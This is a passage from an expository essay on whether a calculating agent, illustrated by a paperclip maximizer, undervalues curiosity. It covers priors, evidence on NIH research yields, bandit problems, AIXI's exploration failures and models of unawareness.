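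The prior can make a large difference. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). After two finds in 100 patches it gives 3/102, or about 2.9%, which is close to the observed 2%. Before the first patch it gives ½, which would make that patch worth 100. Another agent might start as if it had already seen one find in 1,000 patches. It would value the first patch at 0.2, and after the same 100 patches it would value the next at only about 0.55. If inspection costs 1, the agent using Laplace's rule digs and the other doesn't, even though they have seen the same evidence and neither has miscalculated. Probability theory specifies how to revise a prior but gives little guidance on which one to start with.

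A small trial can be worthwhile even when no single inspection is, because it gives evidence about the whole class of patches. Suppose the maximizer thinks there's a 10% chance that odd patches yield 200 units of resources 2% of the time, and a 90% chance that they never yield anything. Inspecting one uses 1 unit and has an expected gain of only 0.1 × 0.02 × 200 = 0.4 units, so no patch is worth inspecting on its own. But if the maximizer expects to come across 10,000 odd patches, it can inspect 200 as a trial and use the results to decide whether to inspect the rest.

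The trial is expected to lose 200 × 0.6 = 120. It has a nearly 10% chance of turning up at least one find, in which case the machine will know that the class is profitable and can inspect the other 9,800 patches for an average profit of 3 each, or 29,400 in all. That chance is worth about 2,900, so the trial is well worth running. If there were only 300 patches in total, the chance would be worth about 30 and the trial would be a mistake. An agent with a long future ahead of it will therefore test classes that it thinks are probably worthless.

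Some kinds of inquiry take a lot of resources even to try, though. Nobody can do a small amount of particle physics the way one can turn over a few patches of dirt. Trials also don't help an agent that is certain a kind of inquiry is never useful, since it sees no chance of learning otherwise.

The agent might do better to use other people's records. A machine that can read starts with centuries of human experience of what turned out to be useful, so it doesn't need to repeat the same investigations. It should correct for the fact that people are more likely to record their successes than their failures. It also has to allow for different goals, because a discovery that made people healthier may be no use for making paperclips. And curious people carried out most of these investigations, so the record doesn't show that a world of calculating agents would have produced one like it.

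### How often research without a stated use has paid

The best records of this kind come from science. American politicians and scientists have argued over a version of this question since 1945, when the engineer Vannevar Bush told the government that medical progress often comes from "remote and unexpected sources" and that nobody could plan it neatly. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted policy to aim research at specific social and economic goals. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) recount the dispute in *Unexpectedness in medical research* and note that neither side had much large-scale evidence.

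There are many examples of research that proved useful in ways no one could have named beforehand. Biologists studying microbes in Yellowstone's hot springs found a bacterium whose heat-resistant enzyme later made it practical to copy DNA in a laboratory. But to estimate the average value of such research, an agent also needs to count the work that led to nothing.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) tried to measure how much of science connects to technology. According to Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, they built a network of the citations among about 32 million research papers and 4.8 million American patents. For each paper, they looked for the shortest chain of citations leading to a later patent, and they found one for 80% of the papers that had been cited at least once. They could also trace 61% of patents back to a paper. The typical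 chain had two to four steps.

An agent shouldn't treat the 80% figure as the chance that a piece of research will be useful, because it leaves out papers that nobody ever cited, which are the clearest failures. A paper can also be three steps from a patent without having contributed to it, since people cite earlier work for many reasons, including politeness. But the network does show that very little of the science that other scientists use is unconnected to technology, which makes it hard to pick out a large class of research that is certain to be useless.

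A study of American medical research comes closer to providing the average that an agent would want. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) traced the outcomes of 365,380 grants, nearly all those that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2007. They started from the grants and looked forward, so the study includes grants that led nowhere.

| What the study looked for | Share of grants |
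|---|---|
| A patent that directly acknowledges the grant | 8.4% |
| A private-sector patent that cites research from the grant | 31% |
| A patent on a marketed drug that directly acknowledges the grant | under 1% |
| A patent on a marketed drug that cites research from the grant | 5% |

So other people made most of the connections, by reading the published research and building on it. An agent that planned to use its discoveries itself would have missed most of these connections if it had counted only its own patents.

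The comparison between kinds of grant bears most directly on the objection. Li and her co-authors called a grant disease-oriented if a program could match its summary to at least one disease in a standard medical vocabulary. Half of the grants qualified. Private-sector patents cited research from 35% of these and 30% of the other grants. Patents on marketed drugs cited the two groups about equally often, although research not aimed at a disease seemed to take longer to be cited. The team also found little difference between research on patients and other research, or between projects that the agency had asked for and projects that scientists had proposed themselves. Even work on simple organisms such as bacteria did almost as well as work on animals closer to humans.

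This supports Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent that funded only research with a named disease would have given up a class of grants with nearly the same yield. But it doesn't show that undirected research yields more, and Li and her co-authors say they found little evidence for that either. The 30% also isn't a rate for curiosity in general, because the NIH exists to improve health and expert reviewers had picked these projects from a larger pool of applications. A scientist who studies a worm without mentioning any disease may still have a fair idea of why medicine might want to know. So the grants are more like the odd patches with loose soil than patches chosen at random.

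Aslan and Yaqub's team measured how often research ends up in a different area from the one its funders expected. Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants with categories such as particular diseases. The team trained a program on those labels and used it to label the publications that came out of 90,962 grants. Across about 1.25 million grant-publication pairs, 70% of the publications had at least one category that the grant didn't have, or 58% after the team merged nearly identical categories. In 13% of pairs (11% after merging), the publication shared no category with its grant.

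To check the program, two experts labelled 38 pairs by hand. They agreed with it on 18 of the 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected, but found an unexpected disease in 4 of the 19 it had marked as expected. The program therefore seems reasonably good at detecting unexpected topics, but it doesn't measure usefulness. A cancer grant that leads to a paper on diabetes counts as unexpected even if the paper is useless. Aslan and colleagues' percentages also exclude grants that yielded no publications they could classify.

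Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes the newest study, which starts from drugs approved since 2000. He and three colleagues used reviewers' scores for projects funded over 27 years to identify the lowest-scoring 40% of grants, which a smaller NIH would not have funded, and looked for drugs linked to them. According to MIT's *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 59.4% of the 557 approved drugs had a patent citing at least one NIH-supported publication, and 51.4% had one citing work from the low-scoring group. Direct links were much rarer, at 7.1%.

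The 51.4% figure is the share of successful drugs that cite at least one low-scoring grant, and there were a great many grants to cite. It doesn't show how likely a low-scoring grant is to contribute to a drug. An agent deciding whether to fund a project needs to know how often grants lead to such uses, and in the earlier study only 5% of all grants had research cited in a drug patent. The 51.4% figure still shows that experts' judgements of promise are a poor reason to write off the research they like least.

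### Cause and cost

None of these links establishes that the research caused the invention. Li and her co-authors point out that patent applicants cite papers to satisfy legal requirements and may have reasons to cite more than they used. Even if a paper did influence an inventor, someone else might have made the same discovery a year later, or the inventor might have reached the result another way. An agent calculating the value of information counts only the improvement over what would have happened anyway.

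The links also miss real influence. Good Science Project, a research policy group, gives the example of the first drugs to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which treat sickle cell anaemia. The drugs' patents don't cite Francisco Mojica's 1992 work, although it led to CRISPR. Citations also leave out what young scientists learn while working on a grant and later use in other jobs. So the figures could be too high or too low, and the errors don't obviously cancel out.

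If 31% of grants led to a patent that cites them, an agent still can't tell from that figure whether the policy was worth its price. It would have to compare the cost of all the grants, including the other 69%, with the value of the successes, because a policy with a 5% success rate can be very profitable while one with a 50% success rate can lose money.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues deal with both problems better than studies that only count citations. They used quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing applications, which gave some areas of research more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. This is close to an experiment that assigns extra funding at random. They found that an additional $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents, or a little over $4 million per patent. That figure includes the cost of the projects that failed.

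Whether that is a good price depends on what a patent is worth. Patents are hard to value, so Azoulay and colleagues offer a range of estimates. Ouellette (2018), in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, says the return to society could be higher, if firms build on knowledge they don't cite, or lower, if many of the citations don't reflect real influence. She has more confidence in the effect on the number of patents. That effect is for extra funding at an agency that already spends more than $30 billion a year on fields it knows well, so an agent would be stretching the evidence if it applied the same rate to a subject nobody had studied.

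## What would it still miss, even when it reasons well?

An agent with good estimates can still miss knowledge that would have been useful to it. It may take a shortcut in estimating the value of looking further, and so look less than it should by its own standard. Better planning can help with that, but not when the agent calculates perfectly and stops before finding something useful because it doesn't expect another look to be worth the effort.

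### One look at a time

Suppose two fair coins lie under cups. The agent can bet that they show the same face or that they show different faces, and it wins 10 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Before it looks, either bet has an expected value of 0. Lifting only one cup doesn't improve this, because the other coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. If the agent lifts both cups, it is certain to win 10.

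If each look costs 2, an agent that uses the one-step calculation buys neither. It values each piece of information as if it had to act immediately after learning it, so a first look would cost 2 and gain nothing. An agent that plans two looks ahead pays 4, wins 10 and nets 6. Planning two looks ahead may not be enough either. If there are three coins and the bet is on whether the number of heads is odd or even, the chances are still 50-50 after seeing any two, and only an agent that considered buying all three looks would find the profit of 4.

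The weak soil test from the ore example, which is worth nothing on its own, is a milder case. Two such tests with independent errors would both come out high about 26% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 0.22, just above the 0.2 at which digging pays. The pair is therefore worth about 0.24, but a one-step agent would turn down both tests at almost any price.

An agent that uses this shortcut can be less inquisitive than it should be, but never more. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study agents that can gather evidence before making one final choice, where each observation reduces the agent's total reward. They prove that whenever the one-step calculation favours another observation, the best possible policy makes one too. If observing once and then choosing beats choosing now, the best policy must also beat choosing now. The reverse doesn't hold,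 because it often takes several observations to change an agent's mind, so the one-step calculation can favour stopping when the best policy would continue.

People use the shortcut anyway because the full calculation is so large. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that finding the best next test means considering every possible sequence of tests, and that decision analysts and builders of expert systems avoid this by assuming only one more test will follow. With 20 available tests, there are about a million possible sets to choose from, not counting the choices of what order to run them in and when to stop.

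Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that working out what a given set of observations is worth can be extremely hard, even in a simple model where one hidden cause affects each observation separately. The problem is #P-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems whose running time stays manageable as the number of observations grows. Choosing the best set is believed to be harder still. They found fast exact methods for observations that form a chain, such as successive readings from a single temperature sensor, but not for several sensors whose readings are related.

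A real agent therefore has to decide how much effort to put into deciding. Making that decision perfectly is also intractable, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), though some reasoning about which calculations to do can still be better than none. According to Hay and colleagues, an optimal agent makes, on average, no more looks than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one look. For the coins, that limit is 10 / 2 = 5 looks.

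On a particular occasion, though, the agent may experiment much more than it does on average. In another of their examples, one option succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the alternative succeeds half the time. After equal numbers of successes and failures with the first option, the agent's beliefs are back where they started. If a trial was worth running at the beginning, it is worth running again, however many the agent has already run. An optimal agent can therefore lose more by experimenting than the answer was ever worth, and an onlooker might well call it obsessively curious.

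### Small amounts of information

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found a further problem for agents that gather information a little at a time. Under certain conditions, the first small amount has zero marginal value, meaning that as the amount shrinks, its value becomes negligible compared with its size. This can happen even to an agent that makes continuous adjustments, like the one in Ramsey's note.

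For example, the maximizer might know that ore lies at one of two depths, each equally likely. It can set its drill to any depth in between, and its loss grows with the square of the error. A perfect survey would be worth 4 and cost 2. A survey that is right 55% of the time has a tenth of the perfect survey's advantage over a coin toss, so a seller might charge a tenth of the price, or 0.2. But a survey's value is proportional to the square of that advantage, so this one is worth only a hundredth of 4, or 0.04. At these prices, the maximizer should buy no survey that is right less than 75% of the time, and it does best with the perfect one. If it considered only whether to buy a survey slightly better than none, it would never buy one at all.

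*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists several conclusions that Radner and Stiglitz drew from this. Agents will not buy small quantities of information, a slight fall in its price can move them from buying none to buying a lot, and they will tend to specialise in producing it. If that is right, an agent that calculates well would investigate a few things thoroughly and ignore most others, whereas a curious person in a museum will often look briefly at many things.

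The result has exceptions. Chade and Schlee point out that it can fail when the agent is exactly balanced between two actions, because even a faint clue will then tip the decision. It also depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the results move the agent's beliefs on average, giving extra weight to large movements. By one such measure, the 55% survey contains a hundredth as much information as the perfect survey, so it isn't surprising that it is worth a hundredth as much. Whitmeyer proves that if the agent can pick the most useful information of any given amount, the first small amount always has positive value.

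For a fixed amount of information, the most useful form is often a small chance of a decisive answer. A 1% chance of the perfect ore survey is worth 0.04 to the maximizer, while a faint hint that leaves its estimate below 0.2 is worth nothing. An agent with a little time to spare would often do better to look for rare but unmistakable evidence than to collect weak clues.

### Giving up on a good lever

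Even an agent that plans perfectly, using no time or computation, can abandon something good. The standard example is a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which is why statisticians call these bandit problems. The agent has to balance exploration, trying options to learn about them, against exploitation, using the option that now looks best.

An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The known lever gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. The new lever gives a reward of 1 on either 90% or 10% of pulls, and the agent thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Each pull of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by 10%.

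The new lever's expected payment is only 0.5, so an agent that ignored the value of learning would never pull it. But it is worth trying even with a simple plan, which is to pull it once, keep it if it pays and go back to the known lever if it doesn't. On average, the first pull earns 0.1 less than the known lever would. Half the time the new lever pays, and the probability that it is good rises to 0.9 and its expected payment to 0.82. Each later pull is then expected to earn 0.22 more than the known lever would, and with discounting the later pulls count as nine. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 × 0.22 − 0.1 = 0.89 more than staying with the known lever.

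The optimal policy allows slightly more failures and gains about 1.05. It keeps pulling the new lever until failures exceed successes by one. At that point, the probability that the lever is good is 0.1, and quitting is optimal.

1. The next pull of the new lever would pay 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on average, so it would lose 0.42 compared with the known lever.
2. Suppose, generously, that this one pull would also reveal for certain which kind of lever it is.
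3. With probability 0.1 the lever would turn out to be good, and the agent would gain 0.3 on every later pull. That is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.27.
4. Real pulls reveal less than that, so the gain is at most 0.27, and the agent should not pay 0.42 for it.

This means that some agents abandon a good lever forever. Let *x* be the chance that a good lever's failures ever exceed its successes by one. The first pull either fails, with probability 0.1, or succeeds, in which case later failures must outnumber later successes by two, which has probability x². So x = 0.1 + 0.9x², and the relevant solution is x = 1/9. One in nine agents that meet a good lever will therefore leave it and earn 0.6 a pull instead of 0.9. Such an agent won't discover its mistake, because it has no reason to pull the lever again and, in this example, no other way to learn about it.

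A more persistent agent could wait until failures exceed successes by two. It would learn more and abandon a good lever only one time in 81, but it would also spend longer on bad ones, and its expected gain would fall from about 1.05 to 0.92.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know what demand is like and can choose among a few prices. He showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth about demand. Two identical sellers could settle on different prices because their first few customers happened to differ.

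The statistician John Gittins proved in 1979 that, for a large class of these problems, the best policy is to give each lever a number based only on its own record and always pull the lever with the highest number. Hay and colleagues state that the levers must be independent and the agent must discount the future at a constant rate. A lever's number, now called its Gittins index, is the amount a lever of known value would have to pay for the agent to be indifferent between the two. The known lever's index is 0.6. The new lever's index starts at about 0.81, although its expected payment is 0.5, and drops to about 0.46 after one failure.

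The extra 0.31 is a bonus for unfamiliarity, much like a curious animal's attraction to novelty. The agent needs no separate motive for it, because the bonus comes entirely from rewards the agent expects to collect later.

No such index exists in general when the agent gathers evidence before a single final choice. Hay and colleagues describe one option worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with even odds. Finding out either option's value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the agent also has a fallback worth 0, it should check the riskier option first, but if the fallback is worth 1, it should start with the safer one. A rule that gave each option a fixed degree of interest would get one of these cases wrong.

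The agent's patience also affects when it gives up, since a more patient agent finds it worthwhile to keep trying for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 per pull instead of 0.9, it stops only when failures exceed successes by two, and it abandons a good lever one time in 81. Greater patience reduces this chance further, but some chance remains at any fixed discount factor.

### An agent that considers every computable world

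The lever agent might go wrong because its world is so small, so a more general agent is a useful comparison. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent with none of a real machine's limits. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. It gives some starting probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, revises these probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of discounted reward. No real computer could run it. AIXI takes no shortcuts in its reasoning, so shortcuts can't explain anything it misses.

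Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act as well as possible in any computable environment. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it sometimes doesn't, because it can stop exploring too soon, and that no choice of starting probabilities would fix this. This surprised people, who had expected an agent that averages over every possibility to strike the right balance between exploring and exploiting.

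*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this happens in a much smaller example. One action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives no reward until some unknown time, then a reward of 1 at every step. The agent assigns probability ½ to this change never happening and ¼ to its having already happened, and spreads the remaining ¼ over later times. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

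At the start, trying the uncertain action is worthwhile. With probability ¼ the agent gets 1 on every step, and otherwise it loses one step's reward, which leaves an average of 0.45. Trying is therefore worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for not trying. But suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now 102/103. Even if another trial would bring full reward immediately in every other case, trying would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. That is less than the 0.5 from not trying, so the agent takes its ½ for ever and never finds out if the other action starts giving rewards at step 150.

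Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a worse case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They construct a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting probabilities that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable rule of behaviour, as long as the rule keeps bringing in some reward. The prior gives a high probability to a world that looks ordinary while the agent follows the rule, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it breaks the rule.

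Suppose the rule is always to pull a lever that the agent expects to give a reward of 0.1. The dogmatic prior might assign the punishing world a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95%. Breaking the rule can then bring at most full reward in the remaining 5% of cases, for an expected reward below 0.05, so the agent keeps pulling the lever. The punishing world and the ordinary one look identical until the agent disobeys, so the 95% never changes. Even if every other lever would give 0.9, the agent would keep pulling the same one and correctly expecting 0.1 from it.

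Leike and Hutter also apply this to a guessing game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit. A dogmatic agent can keep getting only a third of the digits right, though random guessing would get half. An agent that counted only the next reward would avoid this trap because it wouldn't care about being punished later, so planning further ahead makes things worse here.

The agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with, matters so much because the agent controls which evidence it gets. AIXI's prior depends on an arbitrary choice, roughly the programming language used to measure how simple a world is. For an agent that only predicts a stream of data, this choice makes little difference, because the data arrive whatever the agent believes, and a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that acts may never collect the data that would correct a bad prior. Leike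 and Hutter consider the languages that produce their bad priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

### Trying everything

Designers can fix the problem by making the agent explore more than its own forecasts would justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. In another method, BayesExp, the agent explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which is lowered over time. With either method, the agent comes to act optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment.

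Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers nearly perfect reward for ever. By "incapacitated" they mean roughly that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to do anything that might destroy it. In the real world, that would be a severe loss of freedom, since even something as ordinary as a pen can harm a person.

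The proof starts with any course of action that the agent has tried only finitely many times. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen, but in that world trying the action once more would bring the highest possible reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable world can't ignore this one. So if an opportunity keeps coming up, the agent must take it infinitely often. If an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

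As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as acting optimally, since nothing it could do would help. Leike and Hutter make the same criticism, and add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to lose it a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior".

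A more modest alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploring to a mentor, perhaps a human. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. The approach is only as safe as the mentor, and the agent may never discover things the mentor would not have tried.

### By whose standard?

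The agent that leaves a good lever has made no mistake by its own standard. Someone who can see inside the machine will think it should have stayed, but they are using information the agent didn't have and couldn't get without sacrificing too much. The agent might later be glad if an earlier self had already gathered that information, but that doesn't make gathering it worthwhile now.

Part of the agent's ignorance comes from impatience, and part from the risk of doing something it can't undo. Leike and Hutter mention an exception to their results. In fully observable environments where the agent can always get back to any situation, an agent whose planning horizon grows without limit eventually acts optimally. A paperclip maximizer that valued distant paperclips as highly as present ones would therefore accept less ignorance than the lever agent, at least where its experiments couldn't do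 it permanent harm.

The objection compares the agent with a curious creature, but a curious creature has no guarantee of finding everything either, since an animal that tried everything would die. A fairer comparison is with an agent that explores somewhat more than its calculation justifies, like the persistent lever-puller. That agent finds more good levers but earns less on average, provided the odds are what both agents think they are. If both believed that half of new levers were good, but more than about two-thirds were, the persistent one would earn more. But after trying many levers, the calculating agent would notice that new ones were good more often than it expected, and would become more persistent too.

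An agent with a dogmatic prior would never collect those results. This supports the objection better than the patch of dirt does, because the agent is wrong about what would happen if it looked, and it could find that out only by looking. The agent is still behaving correctly by its own standard, but whoever gave it the prior can reasonably call this behavior a defect if they think the punishment is unlikely. If they are right, a built-in drive to explore would let the agent discover its error, but if they are wrong, exploring would ruin the agent.

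## Can it put a value on possibilities it has never thought of?

Unlike AIXI, a real agent works from a short list of possibilities. If a possibility isn't on the list, the agent leaves it out when estimating what information is worth, however valuable that possibility would be.

Decision theorists use the term "unawareness" for not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. Suppose two paperclip machines each find a grey powder in a furnace flue, and testing it would use 20 units of resources. The first machine thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that the powder is a catalyst that would speed up wire-making, for a gain of a million units. That possibility alone makes the test worth 100 units, so the machine runs it. The second machine has no concept of a catalyst. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the powder would make a filler worth 5 units, and that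 otherwise it is useless. It therefore values the test at 1 unit and throws the powder away.

The second machine's probabilities add up to 1 and its arithmetic is correct. It has never considered that the powder might be a catalyst, which is different from considering the idea and giving it a probability of zero. If wire near the powder starts forming unusually fast, the first machine will raise its estimate that the powder is a catalyst, while the second will have to attribute the speed to something it already knows about, such as a draught. A passing remark about catalysts might be enough to make the second machine run the test, even if the remark gave no evidence about this powder.

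The objection is strongest when the agent hasn't thought of a possibility at all. Averages over past discoveries helped an agent that couldn't name a use, but only because it counted "something useful" as a possible answer, and nothing in the formula requires it to do that.

Unawareness comes in degrees. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, imagine someone shopping for a computer. A buyer who has never heard of quantum computers can't think about what one would be worth. A buyer who has read a magazine article about them may know that they factor large numbers quickly and that some property separates them from ordinary computers, but not know what that property is. That buyer can still estimate what a quantum computer would be worth to them.

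### What unawareness costs

In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defines the value of awareness as the improvement in an agent's expected return when it takes every possible state of the world into account. Quiggin's 2013 working paper of the same title illustrates this with two equally likely states.

For the paperclip maximizer, these could be a dry year and a wet year. A factory set up entirely for one kind of year makes 20 paperclips in that kind of year and none in the other. The best compromise makes 14 in either.

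1. A machine that has never thought of wet years sets up for a dry one. It expects 20 and gets 10 on average.
2. A machine that knows about both but can't tell which is coming chooses the compromise and gets 14.
3. A machine that also has a reliable forecast always chooses the right setup and gets 20.

Awareness is therefore worth 14 − 10 = 4, and information is worth a further 20 − 14 = 6. If the compromise made 19, awareness would be worth 9 and information 1. In general, if y* is the most the machine can make by preparing for one state, and ȳ is the most it can make by preparing to make the same amount whichever state occurs, then awareness is worth ȳ − y*/2 and information is worth y* − ȳ. The sum is y*/2, or 10 here, however good the compromise is.

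Quiggin proves a similar result for any number of states. If the agent thinks of only one state, and the probability that it thinks of a given state equals the probability that the state occurs, the two values add up to Σ π(1 − π)y*, where π is the probability of each state and y* is the best possible return in it. If nine years in ten were dry, the sum would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 3.6.

The machine that has never thought of wet years values a forecast at zero, because it sees no way a forecast could change its setup. The forecast would actually be worth the full 10 to it, because it would learn from the word "wet" both that wet years exist and that one was coming. So it undervalues the forecast by 10, however good the compromise is.

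The quality of the compromise does affect what would help. If the compromise is good, merely thinking of wet years recovers most of the loss. An agent that finds forecasts worth little in decisions it fully understands shouldn't conclude that looking for new possibilities is also worth little. For a given best return, overlooking a possibility does the most harm in decisions where forecasts are worth little.

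How much an agent loses by being unaware also depends on what it does while unaware. Quiggin describes another kind of unaware agent, which doesn't distinguish the two states and considers only options that do equally well in both. It would choose the compromise without knowing why that was sensible, and awareness alone would be worth nothing to it.

### How looking can make things worse

An agent that is unaware of some possibilities can also end up worse off by gathering information, even when doing so takes no time or resources. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for such an agent even if it has correct probabilities for everything it is aware of and understands its actions and payoffs. Good's theorem rules this out for a fully aware agent that meets the theorem's conditions.

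Suppose a load of scrap comes from the North, Middle or South yard, each equally likely. The maximizer can run a process that gains 3 if the scrap is from Middle and loses 2 if it isn't. Without looking at the scrap, it expects running the process to yield ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅓, so it leaves the process off. Scrap from North and Middle carries traces of soot, and scrap from Middle and South carries traces of salt. The maximizer has never thought of either kind of trace, but it will understand what a trace means if it sees one.

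1. If the scrap is from Middle, the machine sees soot and salt, works out the source and gains 3.
2. If it is from North, the machine sees soot and rules out South. It now thinks Middle has a probability of ½ and the process is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½. It runs the process and loses 2.
3. If it is from South, the machine sees salt, makes the corresponding mistake and loses 2.

On average, looking yields (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −⅓, while not looking yields 0.

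A machine that knew about both traces would notice that the scrap from North had no salt on it and so identify the yard. This one can't notice that salt is missing, because it has never thought of salt. It treats a trace it becomes aware of as evidence, but it infers nothing from not becoming aware of the other. Galanis attributes the agent's bad choices to this kind of asymmetry.

Unlike Ann in Neth's example, the maximizer can't foresee its mistake, so it has no reason to refuse to look. A stronger urge to look wouldn't help, since a creature that inspected scrap for fun would make the same mistake. The maximizer would do better with a fuller idea of what it might find.

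### None of the above

An agent can at least add an item to its list of possible consequences for whatever the list leaves out. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models an agent that adds one called *x*, meaning "none of the above", to the consequences it can describe. This item may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none.

They illustrate the idea with a choice between an old medicine and a new one that might have unforeseen side effects. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 60% of the time, and years of use have shown no side effects. The patient thinks the new one has a 70% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, and leaves 10% for something nobody has foreseen. If the unforeseen outcome has utility *u*, the new medicine is worth 0.7 + 0.1*u*, so the patient should take it only if *u* is above −1. A patient who left no room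 for surprises might divide the 10% between success and failure in proportion, which would put the chance of success at about 78%. That patient would take the new medicine however bad unforeseen effects tended to be.

Karni and Vierø prove that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, those preferences determine both a probability and a utility for the unforeseen. An observer could therefore work out *u* from the patient's choices. Karni and Vierø interpret a high value as excitement about the unknown and a low one as fear. But the conditions don't determine what the patient's *u* should be, since someone who dreads the unknown and someone who longs for it can both satisfy them all.

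### Pricing a surprise

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that act repeatedly and learn from the results. Its basic agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, which are accounts of what affects what, and is certain that one of them is true. The paper gives two examples of how this can go wrong.

In the first, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. Many escape, and the city ends up with more snakes than before. The governor learns that his model was wrong, although he had seen no value in exploring and had just done what looked best. In the second, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never learn anything. Since they are certain of their model, they see no value in missing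 a day to test it.

Halpern and his co-authors then describe an agent that suspects all its models may be wrong. In simplified form, it values an action *a* at

V*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a)

Here ξ(a) is the probability the agent assigns to action a producing something that none of its models can explain. V(a) is the action's ordinary expected value, including the discounted value of later choices, and v* is the agent's best guess at the value of a discovery that would make it abandon its present beliefs.

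Suppose the maximizer can either run its press, which has an ordinary value of 10 and a 1% chance of a surprise, or experiment with the grey powder, which has an ordinary value of 2 and a 5% chance of a surprise. (In the full model, V(a) also depends on v*, because later choices may bring surprises too. These figures ignore that.)

| v* | Running the press | Experimenting with the powder |
|---|---|---|
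| −100 | 8.9 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 200 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 300 | 12.9 | 16.9 |

The machine should experiment if v* is above 200 and run the press if it is below. Its beliefs about the press and the powder are the same in every row, so its choice depends only on its guess about something it can't describe. The guess could reasonably be negative, since an unforeseen result may be a disaster, as the governor's was.

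Halpern and his co-authors observe that this agent is drawn to novelty only when its known options have low value. If the press had an ordinary value of 50, for example, v* would have to exceed 1,190 before the machine experimented. This holds for any given v*, but a large enough v* can outweigh the value of any known option.

A high v* also doesn't ensure that the agent finds anything. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies an agent that knows there may be useful actions it hasn't thought of. The agent can choose an "explore" action, which has some chance of revealing a new one. The paper shows that if this chance is too low, the agent can never learn to act nearly as well as possible, and if the chance is only a little higher, learning may take an impractically long time.

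Suppose an agent has one useful action left to discover. As *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) states, the agent can't learn to do nearly as well as possible if its chance of finding the action on each successive attempt is always below 1 and those chances add up to a finite total. If the chances are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to about 0.64, and an agent that explores forever still has a 50% chance of never finding the action. If they are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total is infinite and the agent will eventually find it. Both results hold whether or not the agent enjoys the search.

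### Discovering what to want

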